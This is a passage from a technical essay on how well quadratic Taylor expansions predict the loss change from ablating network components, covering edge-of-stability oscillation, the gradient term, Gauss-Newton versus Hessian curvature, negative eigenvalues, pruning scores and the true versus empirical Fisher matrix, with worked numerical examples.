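Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the missing divergence with the third-order term of the expansion. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In their simplified model, one training step gives

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(a − ½bx²).

Here a is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and b is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. While x is small, y grows by ηa per step. Once y is positive, x flips sign and grows in magnitude at every step. When |x| exceeds √(2a/b), the third-order term outweighs the ordinary rise and the sharpness starts to fall. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle repeats. With a = 0.02 and b = 4, the sharpness starts to fall when |x| passes 0.1.

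A gradient computed at one moment of this cycle depends on where the weights happen to be. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, separated the lasting part from the passing part. If the time-averaged weights are w̄ and the current weights are w̄ + xu, where u is the steepest direction and S the sharpness, then

gradient at current weights ≈ gradient at w̄ + xSu + ½x²∇S.

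The middle part of the gradient changes sign with x and averages to zero, but the last part, which pushes the sharpness down, does not. A smooth path built from only the averages stayed close to the actual path of gradient descent in weight space. Averaging the weights thus removes the oscillating part of the gradient, but the average w̄ need not be a minimum, because training is still making progress along other directions.

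### How much the oscillation changes an ablation

Suppose the weights are displaced by x along a direction with curvature 2/η, and removing a component moves them by c along the same direction. The gradient there is 2x/η, so the gradient term is 2xc/η. The curvature term is ½(2/η)c² = c²/η. The ratio of the gradient term to the curvature term is therefore 2x/c. The curvature cancels, so the same ratio holds for any other steep direction, including those in a network trained with Adam.

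The table shows this for η = 0.01 and x = 0.002. The last column uses x ≈ −0.002, the value after one more training step.

| Step c | Gradient term | Curvature term | Predicted change | Predicted change one training step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.020 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| −0.005 | −0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
| −0.002 | −0.0008 | 0.0004 | −0.0004 | 0.0012 |

For the largest step, ignoring the gradient introduces an error of about 8%. For the middle one, the prediction changes ninefold between two consecutive training steps. The smallest step ends exactly at the minimum, so removal lowers the loss. Because the loss in this example is exactly quadratic, the measured changes would match all of these predictions. The swings are real for each checkpoint, but they depend on when training stopped, so we can learn little about the component from them. They matter mainly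 for single weights and small components, whose steps are about as short as the oscillation.

### Small batches and language models

Most training computes each gradient on a small random batch, and the 2021 experiments showed that the sharpness need not settle at 2/η in that case. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), Andreyev and Beneventano proposed that a curvature measured on the batches settles near 2/η instead. Their evidence came mostly from image networks.

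Cai and colleagues tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 language-model training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. From each checkpoint, they simulated further training at several learning rates on a quadratic approximation of the loss, with a penalty added to cancel negative curvature. At many checkpoints the simulation diverged at about the learning rate in use, which places those models at the edge of stability. Once the learning rate had been cut enough, the simulation stayed bounded, in some runs for the rest of training. It also stayed bounded after the early phase of training for batches of 256, but not for batches of 512 or 1,024.

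Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, dispute the finding on small batches. They point out that Cai and colleagues simulated at most 50 steps, which covers very little text when batches are small. Their own simulations, on a model with 150 million parameters, each ran for up to 10% of the training text. Most of training took place within a factor of two of the edge, even with one sequence per batch. Gradient noise caused the instability at small batch sizes, and step length caused it at large ones. The two groups agree that models leave the edge as the learning rate decays.

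A finished model whose learning rate has decayed is therefore a better case for the expansion than a checkpoint from the middle of training. Cutting the learning rate tenfold changes the factor at the edge from −1 to 0.8, so 20 further steps would reduce an oscillation to about 1% of its size if the curvature stayed the same. Meterez and colleagues also trained on a quadratic model of the loss, built with the Gauss-Newton matrix, and compared the result with real training. Starting halfway through training, the quadratic model predicted the fall in the loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the training text. Starting from the 90% mark, it did so for 8.4% to 10%, and 10% was the longest stretch they tested. These results are for optimiser steps, so they don't show that the same quadratic model can predict the effect of removing a head.

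### Training that never settles

Early stopping leaves a nonzero gradient, and the gradient can also stay nonzero after the loss stops improving. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports this for a ResNet101 image network and the language model TransformerXL. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* starts from the observation that weights trained on random batches often oscillate indefinitely.

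Gradient noise alone can produce this. Suppose the loss has curvature h along one direction and each batch adds a random error of typical size σ to the gradient. Gradient descent moves the weight back towards the minimum while the errors push it away, and its average squared distance from the minimum settles at ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, h = 10 and σ = 1, the weight is typically 0.023 from the minimum, and the gradient there is 0.23. The average loss stays 0.0026 above the minimum, so the loss curve looks flat. Using the same ratio 2x/c, the gradient term for a removal step of 0.5 in this direction is typically 9% of the curvature term.

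Pruning creates a gradient even in a network that had none. After a first removal step d, the gradient becomes g + Hd. In the earlier two-weight example, deleting the first weight gives the second a gradient of −0.9, through the cross term. Deleting the second weight then raises the loss by 1.4, with 0.9 from the gradient and 0.5 from the curvature. Without the gradient term, the predicted increase would be only 0.5. This is one reason van der Ouderaa and colleagues, who prune language models in several rounds, offer an optional update to the remaining weights between rounds that reduces the gradient. Laurent and colleagues compared predictions with and without the gradient term.

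### Loss that grows more slowly than a parabola

Even at a true minimum, where the gradient is zero, the curvature term can mispredict the change in loss. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) trained the image networks VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 by gradient descent until the loss stopped falling or fell very slowly. They plotted the loss along the gradient direction from a point on each training path. Around the minimum, the loss grew more slowly than a parabola in all three networks, because the curvature fell with distance from the minimum.

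This gives another explanation for the edge of stability. If the curvature at the bottom of a valley exceeds 2/η but falls off on both sides, gradient descent ends up jumping between two points on opposite sides instead of settling at the bottom or diverging. Damian and colleagues instead explain the bounded oscillation by a drift in other directions towards flatter regions, and both effects could occur in the same network.

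When curvature falls along an ablation step, the quadratic prediction is too high. For example, the loss ln(cosh x) has a minimum at 0 with curvature 1. A step of 3 raises the loss by 2.31, but the quadratic prediction is 4.5. Ma and colleagues found that, over longer distances, the loss has a small, sharp well inside a larger, flat one. The overestimate would be even larger for an ablation that leaves the small well, but they plotted the loss only along gradient and random directions and did not remove components.

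In the two-label example the quadratic prediction was too low instead. Both errors occur because the curvature changes along the path. The exact loss change is the gradient term plus ½dᵀH̄d, where H̄ is a weighted average of the Hessian along the path, with the most weight near the start. The prediction therefore overestimates the curvature term if the curvature falls along the path and underestimates it if the curvature rises.

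The same component can produce either error. Suppose it still adds 4 to the logit of the correct label, but the rest of the network now subtracts 4. The intact network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, where the loss curves most. Removing the component raises the loss from 0.69 to 4.02, a change of 3.33. The gradient and curvature terms are both 2, so the quadratic prediction is 4, which is 20% too high. Without the gradient term, the prediction would be 2, which is 40% too low.

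### Keeping and checking the gradient

The gradient term is worth keeping even in a network that has converged. Training minimises the average loss over the training data, so convergence makes only the average gradient zero. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 2)² on one kind of text and ½w² on another, and both are equally common. Training settles at w = 1, where the gradient is −1 on the first kind of text and +1 on the second.

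| Examples | Gradient term | Curvature term | Measured change when w is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of text | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second kind of text | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The curvature term is the same in every row, so without the gradient term the prediction is 0.5 for all three. Most interpretability work has this problem, because researchers typically measure an ablation on prompts for one task, and a network that is well trained on average can still have a large gradient on those prompts.

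It also helps to compute the gradient term on held-out batches, because a network that has memorised its training data can have almost no gradient on that data and a large one on new text. If the gradient term for a component is 0.010 on one held-out batch and −0.008 on another, the average is mostly noise. Each value can still be correct for the change measured on its own batch, but the term gives no reliable estimate for other text.

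Anyone with access to the training run can also average the weights over the last steps, which cancels most of the oscillation. When Meterez and colleagues tested stability, they averaged the weights over the last 4% of the training text and expanded the loss around the average. Averaging does not remove the gradient due to weight decay, because that always points the same way. The averaged network also differs slightly from the final checkpoint, so the ablation has to be measured on the averaged network too.

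## Negative curvature and the dropped part of the Hessian

Including the gradient term takes little compute, so most shortcuts approximate the curvature term, ½ dᵀHd. The usual one replaces the Hessian H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature when the loss is convex in the network's outputs. The full Hessian can have negative curvature along d, which lowers the predicted loss change. If the predicted change becomes negative, removing the component should improve the network. This prediction can be right, but it can also be wrong if the curvature changes sign long before the component is fully removed.

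### Where negative curvature comes from

Take a network with a single output f(w) and a loss ℓ(f) on one example. By the chain rule, the gradient is ℓ′∇f, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss in the output and ∇f lists the slopes of the output in the weights. Differentiating again with the product rule gives

H = ℓ″ ∇f∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f.

The Gauss-Newton matrix, ℓ″ ∇f∇fᵀ, contains the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. The residual term, ℓ′ ∇²f, contains the curvature of the output with respect to the weights.

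A classifier or language model has many outputs, one logit per label or word. The split is then H = G + R, with

G = JᵀAJ and R = Σₖ gₖ∇²fₖ.

J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, A is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, and gₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output k. Both matrices are averages over the examples.

Along a step d, the Gauss-Newton curvature is (Jd)ᵀA(Jd), where Jd is the first-order change in the outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, it never curves downwards as they change, so this curvature can't be negative. Squared error is convex in the outputs, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is convex in the logits. With these losses, any negative curvature must come from R, which can be negative because gₖ and the curvature of fₖ along d can each have either sign.

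### An example with negative curvature

Suppose the loss depends on a component's gate as

L(α) = ½(α² − 4)².

Suppose the output is α² and the target is 4. The intact network, at α = 1, outputs 1, so its error is −3. The output has slope 2 and curvature 2 at that point, so the gradient is −3 × 2 = −6. The Hessian is the sum of the Gauss-Newton curvature, 2² = 4, and the residual term, −3 × 2 = −6, which gives −2.

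Removing the component raises the loss from 4.5 to 8, a change of +3.5.

| Prediction | Gradient term | Curvature term | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full quadratic prediction | +6 | −1 | +5 |
| Gauss-Newton in place of the Hessian | +6 | +2 | +8 |
| Hessian term alone | omitted | −1 | −1 |

The Hessian term alone, which is the only term left if we assume that training has converged, predicts that the ablation lowers the loss, but the ablation raises it. The Gauss-Newton version gets the sign right but predicts more than twice the actual change. The full quadratic prediction is 1.5 too high because the curvature changes between α = 1 and α = 0. The third derivative at α = 1 is 12, which contributes −12/6 = −2, and the fourth is also 12, which contributes 12/24 = +0.5. Adding both gives 5 − 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, which is exact because L is a polynomial of degree four.

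The negative curvature in this example depends on where the gate sits. The output is α² if it is the product of two weights in successive layers, both equal to 1, and the gate scales both. If the gate scales only one of them, the output is α and the loss is ½(α − 4)². The gradient is then −3, the Gauss-Newton curvature is 1 and the residual term is zero, so the prediction is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, which is exactly right. Both gates lead to the same ablated network, with an output of zero, but by different paths. This is a reason to gate a component at one point instead of shrinking its incoming and outgoing weights together.

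In the two-weight example, R contributes −6 when both weights move up together and +6 when one moves up and the other moves down by the same amount. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, in linear networks with one hidden layer and squared error, the eigenvalues of R come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign. Their size depends on how strongly the network's errors still vary with its inputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix can thus underestimate the curvature in some directions and overestimate it in others.

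### When the residual term is small

For squared error, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) bounds the difference between the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian. If no output has a curvature larger than C in any direction, the difference is at most C times the sum of the absolute errors. The residual term R is therefore small if the network fits its data almost perfectly or if its outputs are almost linear in the weights. In the example above, C is 2 and the error is 3, so the bound is 6, which is exactly the size of R.

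A network meets the condition on the errors if its fit to the data keeps improving. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) proves, under idealised assumptions, that the norm of the residual term decays exponentially during training.

*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) notes that a zero gradient does not guarantee that the dropped term is small. Suppose a network with one weight, w = 1, is trained on two examples, and the loss is half the squared error. For the first example, the output is w and the target is −1, so the error is 2. For the second, the output is w² and the target is 2, so the error is −1. The gradients are 2 and −2, which average to zero. The average Gauss-Newton curvature is 2.5 and the average residual term, which Gauss-Newton drops, is −1, so the true curvature is 1.5. The Gauss-Newton matrix overestimates the curvature by two thirds, even at this minimum.

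*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) gives a common argument for ignoring R near a minimum. If the slopes ℓ′ on the individual examples average to about zero and are uncorrelated with the output curvatures ∇²f, their products also average to about zero. In the two-example case, the slopes and curvatures are correlated because the only example with a curved output is also the one with the negative error.

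Language models do not necessarily meet the near-perfect-fit condition, because the next word of a text is often uncertain. Meterez and colleagues fitted the loss curves of their language models and found that the loss approaches about 2.5. At that loss, the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) gets a typical probability of 8%. With cross-entropy, gₖ is the model's probability for token k, minus 1 if k is the correct token. The slope for this correct token is therefore −0.92, close to the limit of −1.

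A high loss doesn't mean that R is large, because the errors can cancel. Suppose a model gives "John" a probability of 0.6 after some sentence, and 60% of the texts that contain the sentence continue with "John". The slope for "John" is −0.4 in those texts and +0.6 in the rest, so it averages to zero. The curvature of the logit depends only on the sentence, so it is the same in all these texts, and the products of slope and curvature also average to zero. R therefore reflects how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, not how uncertain the text is. The errors cancel in the same way when labels are drawn from the model, which is why the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the true Fisher matrix.

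This cancellation can fail on the prompts that interpretability researchers use. If the correct answer to a prompt is always "John" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the slope is −0.4 every time. R can therefore be larger on task prompts than on ordinary text, which is another reason to compute the curvature on the examples used for the ablation.

Outputs can also be nearly linear in the weights, and *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) describes two such cases. Very wide networks can stay close to linear in their weights throughout training. In ReLU networks, the output is piecewise linear in the weights of any single layer, so R is zero within each layer and nonzero only between layers. Away from the ReLU kinks, the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix therefore give exactly the same prediction for the effect of zeroing a neuron's outgoing weights.

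Attention does not have this property, because the softmax it uses is curved. Jahan and Rahman (2025), in *Can Hessian-Based Insights Support Fault Diagnosis in Attention-based Models?*, estimated the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, for separate parts of three attention models. In the language model DistilBERT, the trace was −2.24 for the query weights and 3.12 for the key weights, which produce the two inputs to the attention scores, and 1.75 for the output weights. A Gauss-Newton matrix can't have a negative trace, so the residual term R must contribute −2.24 or less for the query weights. The word-attention layer of a document classifier had a trace of −5.72. In these parts of the models, the negative curvature from R therefore exceeds the positive curvature from the Gauss-Newton matrix, averaged across directions.

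The quadratic prediction can be poor even when the residual term R is small. In the two-label example, the logits are exactly linear in the gate, so R is zero, but the prediction was far too low.

### Measurements in recent models

Hong and colleagues measured the error from dropping the residual term R in small networks that classify handwritten digits. They used the tanh function instead of the ReLU so that R would not vanish within a layer. They replaced the exact Hessian in stages with K-FAC, an approximation that takes much less compute, and measured how much of the total error each stage added. Dropping R accounted for 3.5% of the error after 10 passes through the training data, 2.6% after 100 and 0.04% after 1,000. After 100 passes, its share was 0.1% in a network of depth 1 and 2.6% in one of depth 8.

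These shares look negligible partly because K-FAC's other errors are large. Hong and colleagues used each approximation to predict how removing training examples and retraining would change the network. After 10 passes, dropping the residual term caused 72% of the total decline in prediction quality, although it added only 3.5% of the curvature error. After 1,000 passes, it caused 5% of the decline. Unlike ablation predictions, theirs use the inverse of the Hessian, which magnifies errors in flat directions. Still, a small average error in the curvature is weak evidence of a small error for a particular task.

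Meterez and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix in their language model. The largest eigenvalues agreed at every batch size, but the smaller ones fell off more slowly in the Hessian, so the matrices differ more in the flatter directions.

The results changed when Meterez and colleagues divided the curvature by the scale that Adam assigns to each weight. The negative eigenvalues of this rescaled Hessian were as large as the positive ones for a batch size of 64, and much larger for 1,024. The directions of negative curvature lay almost entirely in the weights that feed into the model's neurons. They suspect the cause is neurons that hardly ever activate, whose weights get such a small scale that dividing by it inflates the curvature. An ablation prediction uses the ordinary Hessian, so these large negative eigenvalues do not directly affect it.

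To test how well the outputs follow a linear approximation, Meterez and colleagues also trained a version that made the network linear in its weights but kept the true cross-entropy loss. With one sequence per batch, starting 70% of the way through training, this version predicted the fall in the loss to within 10% for 4.5% of the training text, compared with 1.0% for the quadratic model. So late in training, much of the quadratic model's error comes from approximating the loss by a parabola rather than from linearising the network. When started 10% or 20% of the way through training, both versions failed almost immediately. They left a closer study of the dropped term to future work.

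Optimisers seem to work well without the residual term. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and Vyas (2025) trained transformers of up to 150 million parameters with the full Gauss-Newton matrix and needed 5.4 times fewer iterations than with strong existing optimisers. But a matrix that gives good optimiser steps may not predict how much an ablation changes the loss.

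The residual term can also be measured for a single component. For cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton curvature at the gate is the variance of the logits' slopes in α, weighted by the model's probabilities. In the two-label example this variance is 0.283, which equals the whole second derivative. The full curvature L″(1) can be estimated as the difference between the loss slopes at gate values slightly above and below 1, divided by the distance between those values. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use the same differencing for whole weight vectors, which takes two gradient computations. They show that rounding errors swamp the result if the step is too small, especially in 16-bit arithmetic. The residual term is the difference between the full and Gauss-Newton curvatures. If it is as large as the Gauss-Newton curvature, as in the α² example,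 the outputs curve strongly along the path and the quadratic prediction needs checking.

### Negative eigenvalues after training

At a minimum the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, but researchers have repeatedly found them in trained networks. Sagun and colleagues computed exact Hessians for small networks, including one with about 5,000 parameters. Negative eigenvalues remained after the loss had stopped falling, although they were much smaller in magnitude than the largest positive ones. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) reports that Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues also found small negative eigenvalues at low training loss. The same paper found that the sum of the negative eigenvalues grows in magnitude in proportion to the training loss. This is consistent with the negative eigenvalues coming from R, which shrinks as the errors shrink.

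Large language models may have larger negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and reported "extremely large negative eigenvalues" on Wikipedia text. They used only 10 iterations of their estimation method, did not know the model's training data, and call the result only indicative.

The negative curvature is at least partly real. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) reports that moving along negative directions can lower the loss substantially even after training has finished. How well this curvature predicts the effect of an ablation depends on how far the loss follows its quadratic approximation in such a direction.

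Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, compared the true loss with its quadratic approximation in an image network with 3.3 million parameters trained on handwritten digits. They moved the weights along single eigenvectors of the Hessian, with steps equal to a multiple of the gradient's component in that direction. Along the direction of largest positive curvature, the approximation overestimated the change in loss for long steps but stayed acceptable up to a multiple of 1. Along the direction of most negative curvature, it became very inaccurate once the multiple exceeded 0.05. They plot these results for the 50th training step and report similar behaviour throughout training.

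They then fitted a parabola to the true loss over a wider range in each direction. Its curvature was always larger than the Hessian's eigenvalue, and the gap was much wider in the negative directions, so a quadratic prediction based on a negative eigenvalue will tend to underestimate the loss. The negative directions were also unstable, since a direction with negative curvature at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps.

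These results come from one small network and one dataset, and Alain and colleagues make no claim beyond them. But we should expect the parabola to fail more generally, because the loss can't fall below zero, while a parabola with negative curvature falls without limit. Any predicted decrease larger than the intact loss must be wrong. Suppose the intact loss is 0.5, and a removal moves the weights a distance of 3 along a direction with curvature −2 and no gradient. The curvature term predicts a change of −9, but the loss can fall by at most 0.5.

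### What the usual remedies hide

Negative estimates are a problem for pruning methods that delete the lowest-scoring units, because these methods delete the units with the most negative estimates first. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned the image network ResNet-18 without retraining, Optimal Brain Damage's scores agreed well with the measured changes in loss once both were squared, but pruning with the signed scores performed poorly. They explain that the Hessian's diagonal is not positive for every unit, and that removing the units with negative estimates made the network less stable.

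Sorting by signed scores also favors units with inaccurate estimates. A unit with an estimate of −5 is pruned before one with an estimate of 0.01, although −5 suggests a large effect and the expansion is least reliable for large effects. A unit whose removal would hardly change the loss is usually safer to prune.

There are four common remedies. The first takes the absolute value of the estimate. The second, which Molchanov and colleagues chose, squares it. The third uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature from being negative. The fourth is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction and so raises every prediction by ½λ‖d‖². The table applies all four to the α² example and to two simple components with a gate on their output, a helpful one with loss ½(α − 1)² and a harmful one with loss ½α². Damping uses λ = 2, the smallest value that removes the negative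 curvature from the α² example.

| Score | α² example | Helpful component | Harmful component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Quadratic prediction | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Its absolute value | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its square | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gauss-Newton with the gradient term | 8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gauss-Newton without the gradient term | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damped Hessian with the gradient term | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

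Taking the absolute value or the square of the estimated loss change gives a helpful and a harmful component the same score if their estimated effects are the same size. This suits a pruner who wants to delete only components with little effect, but the pruned network keeps its harmful components. Both scores are a bad choice for a researcher who wants to know what a component contributes. The squared score is also not in units of loss, so it doesn't estimate a loss change.

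A prediction that uses the Gauss-Newton matrix can still identify harmful components if it keeps the gradient term. Without that term, every score is zero or positive, so no removal can appear to help. In the α² example, the prediction without the gradient term is 2, which is as close to the true value of 3.5 as the full quadratic prediction is. This is luck, because the omitted gradient term (+6) mostly cancels the omitted residual and higher-order terms (−4.5 in total).

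Damping can make a harmful component look useful, and it inflates the score of any component whose ablation requires a long step. Methods that invert the Hessian, such as Optimal Brain Surgeon, need protection against zero or negative curvature. An ablation prediction only multiplies the Hessian by the step, so negative curvature causes no numerical problem and damping adds error.

Some optimisers instead replace each negative eigenvalue with its absolute value and set the step length to one over that value. Alain and colleagues searched for the best step length along each eigenvector. It was close to one over the eigenvalue in positive directions, but seemed unrelated to the eigenvalue in negative directions. There is therefore little support for using the absolute value to estimate the curvature over a longer distance.

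Removing part of a network sometimes improves it, so hiding predicted decreases in the loss can hide real ones. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, zeroed attention heads in StarCoder2, a family of language models for code. They chose heads whose attention patterns best indicated whether the model's next token would be correct, and tested each choice on 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. In the largest model, zeroing a few heads gave a net gain of up to 271 correct answers on predicting the end of a line, or 13.6% of the 2,000 completions. On completing text strings, the best gain in any model was 112.

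Half of these completions were wrong to begin with, so removing a head has more room to help than it would on ordinary code. Katzy and colleagues also measured accuracy, not loss. Even so, a score that can't be negative would miss heads whose removal helps, or present them as important. But in the smallest model, which has 720 heads, accuracy collapsed after they zeroed between 100 and 400 heads, depending on the task and how they chose the heads.

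A signed prediction is therefore the better starting point for studying what components do. If it predicts a decrease in loss, the gradient and curvature terms should be looked at separately. If the decrease comes from the gradient, weakening the component slightly already lowers the loss, which a run with the gate at 0.9 can confirm. A decrease that comes only from negative curvature is weaker evidence, because it relies on the curvature staying negative all the way to α = 0, and checking this requires running the full ablation.

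## Replacing the Hessian with a Fisher matrix

A signed prediction needs a curvature term. Computing the Hessian requires second derivatives, so practitioners often replace it with a Fisher matrix, which requires only gradients. Two different matrices are called the Fisher matrix. They differ only in which label is used in the loss, but in the two-label example this changes the curvature by a factor of 55.

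### Two averages of squared gradients

Let g be the gradient of −ln p(y|x), the network's loss on input x with label y. Both Fisher matrices are averages of ggᵀ over a set of inputs. The true Fisher F uses labels drawn at random from the network's own probabilities for each x, while the empirical Fisher F̂ uses the labels in the data.

Along a removal step d, the curvature from either matrix is the average of (gᵀd)², the squared first-order change in the loss. At a gate this is the average squared slope, which can't be negative. A backward pass gives the slopes for all components at once, so the score takes almost no extra compute.

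The names are confusing. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, warn that statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for F, because F is also computed from a finite sample of inputs. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, decline to call F̂ a Fisher matrix and describe it as a measure of noise, meaning how much the gradient varies between examples.

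### What the true Fisher predicts

For a network with softmax outputs and cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss in the logits is p − e, where p lists the network's probabilities and e has a 1 at the label and zeros elsewhere. Averaging (p − e)(p − e)ᵀ over labels drawn from p gives diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal. Differentiating p − e once more in the logits gives the same matrix, since e is a constant. This is the matrix A in the Gauss-Newton formula JᵀAJ, and therefore

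F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J = G.

Kunstner and colleagues prove this for a wider class of losses, including squared error. The proof works because the curvature of these losses with respect to the network's outputs does not depend on the label.

The true Fisher F is also the Hessian of the KL divergence from the intact network's output distribution, evaluated at the intact network. There the KL divergence's derivative with respect to every logit is zero, so both the gradient term and the residual term of the Hessian vanish. The quadratic prediction of the KL divergence is therefore ½ dᵀFd, which is never negative.

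Laurent and colleagues point out that Optimal Brain Damage therefore predicts the KL divergence, not the loss on the data's labels, when it uses the Gauss-Newton matrix and omits the gradient. The KL divergence averages the change in loss over all possible labels, weighted by the intact network's probabilities, instead of using only the label in the data. In the two-label example, removing the component raises the loss by 0.675 for the label the network favours and lowers it by 3.325 for the other. Weighting these changes by 0.982 and 0.018 gives 0.603, the KL divergence measured earlier.

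Omitting the gradient made the predictions worse in two of the three networks that Laurent and colleagues pruned. They removed more than 95% of the weights in 140 rounds, without retraining in between. In a small digit classifier, the loss changed by 1.83 when they chose which weights to remove without the gradient term and by 1.05 with it. In an 18-layer image network, the changes were 1.95 and 1.22. In VGG11 they were 0.89 and 0.86, and Laurent and colleagues suggest that the link to the KL divergence could explain why the gradient mattered so little there.

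### The empirical Fisher on a single example

Suppose a network chooses between two labels, and the gate changes the difference between their logits at a rate s. Let p be the probability of the observed label. The slope of the loss is −s(1 − p), so the empirical Fisher is s²(1 − p)². If the other label had occurred, the slope would have been sp. The true Fisher weights the two squared slopes by the probabilities of their labels:

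p · s²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) · s²p² = s²p(1 − p).

Dividing the first result by the second gives

empirical ÷ true = (1 − p)/p.

The ratio depends only on the probability of the observed label. The table uses s = 4, as in the two-label example. In the middle row, the rest of the network subtracts 4, so the observed label has probability 1/2.

| Probability of the observed label | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher | Empirical ÷ true |
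|---|---|---|---|
| 0.982 (confident and right) | 0.0052 | 0.2826 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 (undecided) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.018 (confident and wrong) | 15.43 | 0.2826 | 55 |

On one example, the empirical Fisher at the gate is the square of the gradient, so it adds no information beyond the gradient itself. For the confident network, the quadratic prediction is 0.213 with the true Fisher but 0.074 with the empirical Fisher, barely above the 0.072 from the gradient alone.

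Kunstner and colleagues trace the error to a poor choice of which curvature to keep. The empirical Fisher is formally a Gauss-Newton matrix, but it treats the probability of the observed label, rather than the logits, as the network's output. It therefore keeps the curvature of the logarithm and drops the curvature of the probability. For the confident network, the dropped part is 0.277 out of 0.283, or 98% of the curvature. The dropped part shrinks as the fit improves when the logits are the output, but not when the probability is.

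### When labels follow the model's own distribution

The errors on single examples cancel if the labels occur as often as the network expects. In the example, 98.2% of the labels would then contribute 0.0052 and 1.8% would contribute 15.43, and the average is 0.2826, the true Fisher. The same holds for any number of labels. More generally, if the network gives its preferred label a probability p and that label occurs with frequency q, the ratio of the two matrices is

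q(1 − p)/p + (1 − q)p/(1 − p),

which equals 1 when q = p. For a network that always gives its preferred label 0.982, the result depends heavily on q.

| How often the preferred label is right | Empirical Fisher | Empirical ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (memorised data) | 0.0052 | 0.018 |
| 98.2% (calibrated) | 0.283 | 1 |
| 90% (overconfident) | 1.548 | 5.5 |

For the same network, the empirical Fisher can therefore be far too small on memorised data and several times too large on new data. It can also be far too small on prompts with a single correct answer, which interpretability researchers favour, when the model answers them confidently.

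Kunstner and colleagues list two conditions for the empirical Fisher to be a good approximation near a minimum: the network must be able to represent the true distribution of labels, and the data must be plentiful relative to its capacity. They consider both unlikely in practice, since large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, and every individual gradient then approaches zero. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good approximation either. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation only on data that matched the model's assumptions, even though the model's accuracy was 73% on that data and at least 85% on data that violated them.

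A low loss doesn't guarantee that the two matrices are close either. Thomas and colleagues bound the distance between them by the χ² divergence, which divides the squared error in each probability by the model's probability. If a label occurs 1% of the time and the model gives it 0.01%, the average loss is only 0.036 above the lowest possible, but the χ² divergence is 0.98. With two possible labels, the empirical Fisher is then 100 times the true one.

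More data does not correct the scale of the empirical Fisher if the model's assumed noise is wrong. Thomas and colleagues give the example of estimating a mean θ with the loss ½(x − θ)². The curvature is 1 whatever the data, but the empirical Fisher at the minimum is the variance of x. If the data have a standard deviation of 10, the empirical Fisher is 100, even with infinitely many samples.

Thomas and colleagues computed the Hessian, the true Fisher and the empirical Fisher exactly for five small architectures, with images reduced to 7 × 7 grey pixels. Early in training, the three matrices came to point in very similar directions. The Hessian and the true Fisher were also close in size, but the empirical Fisher was larger. The two Fisher matrices differed substantially even at some low training losses.

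### The case for the empirical Fisher

*WoodFisher* (Singh and Alistarh, 2020) defends using the empirical Fisher for pruning. It compares the empirical Fisher with the Hessian in a small ten-class image classifier, using 100 examples. The two matrices had the same pattern of large and small entries, even early in training, and differed mainly in scale. In response to Kunstner and colleagues, Singh and Alistarh report that individual gradients did not vanish in their well-trained networks, and that a few hundred examples were enough. But the classifier in the comparison got only 41.8% of test images right, so it was probably far from the confident regime in which the two Fisher matrices differ most.

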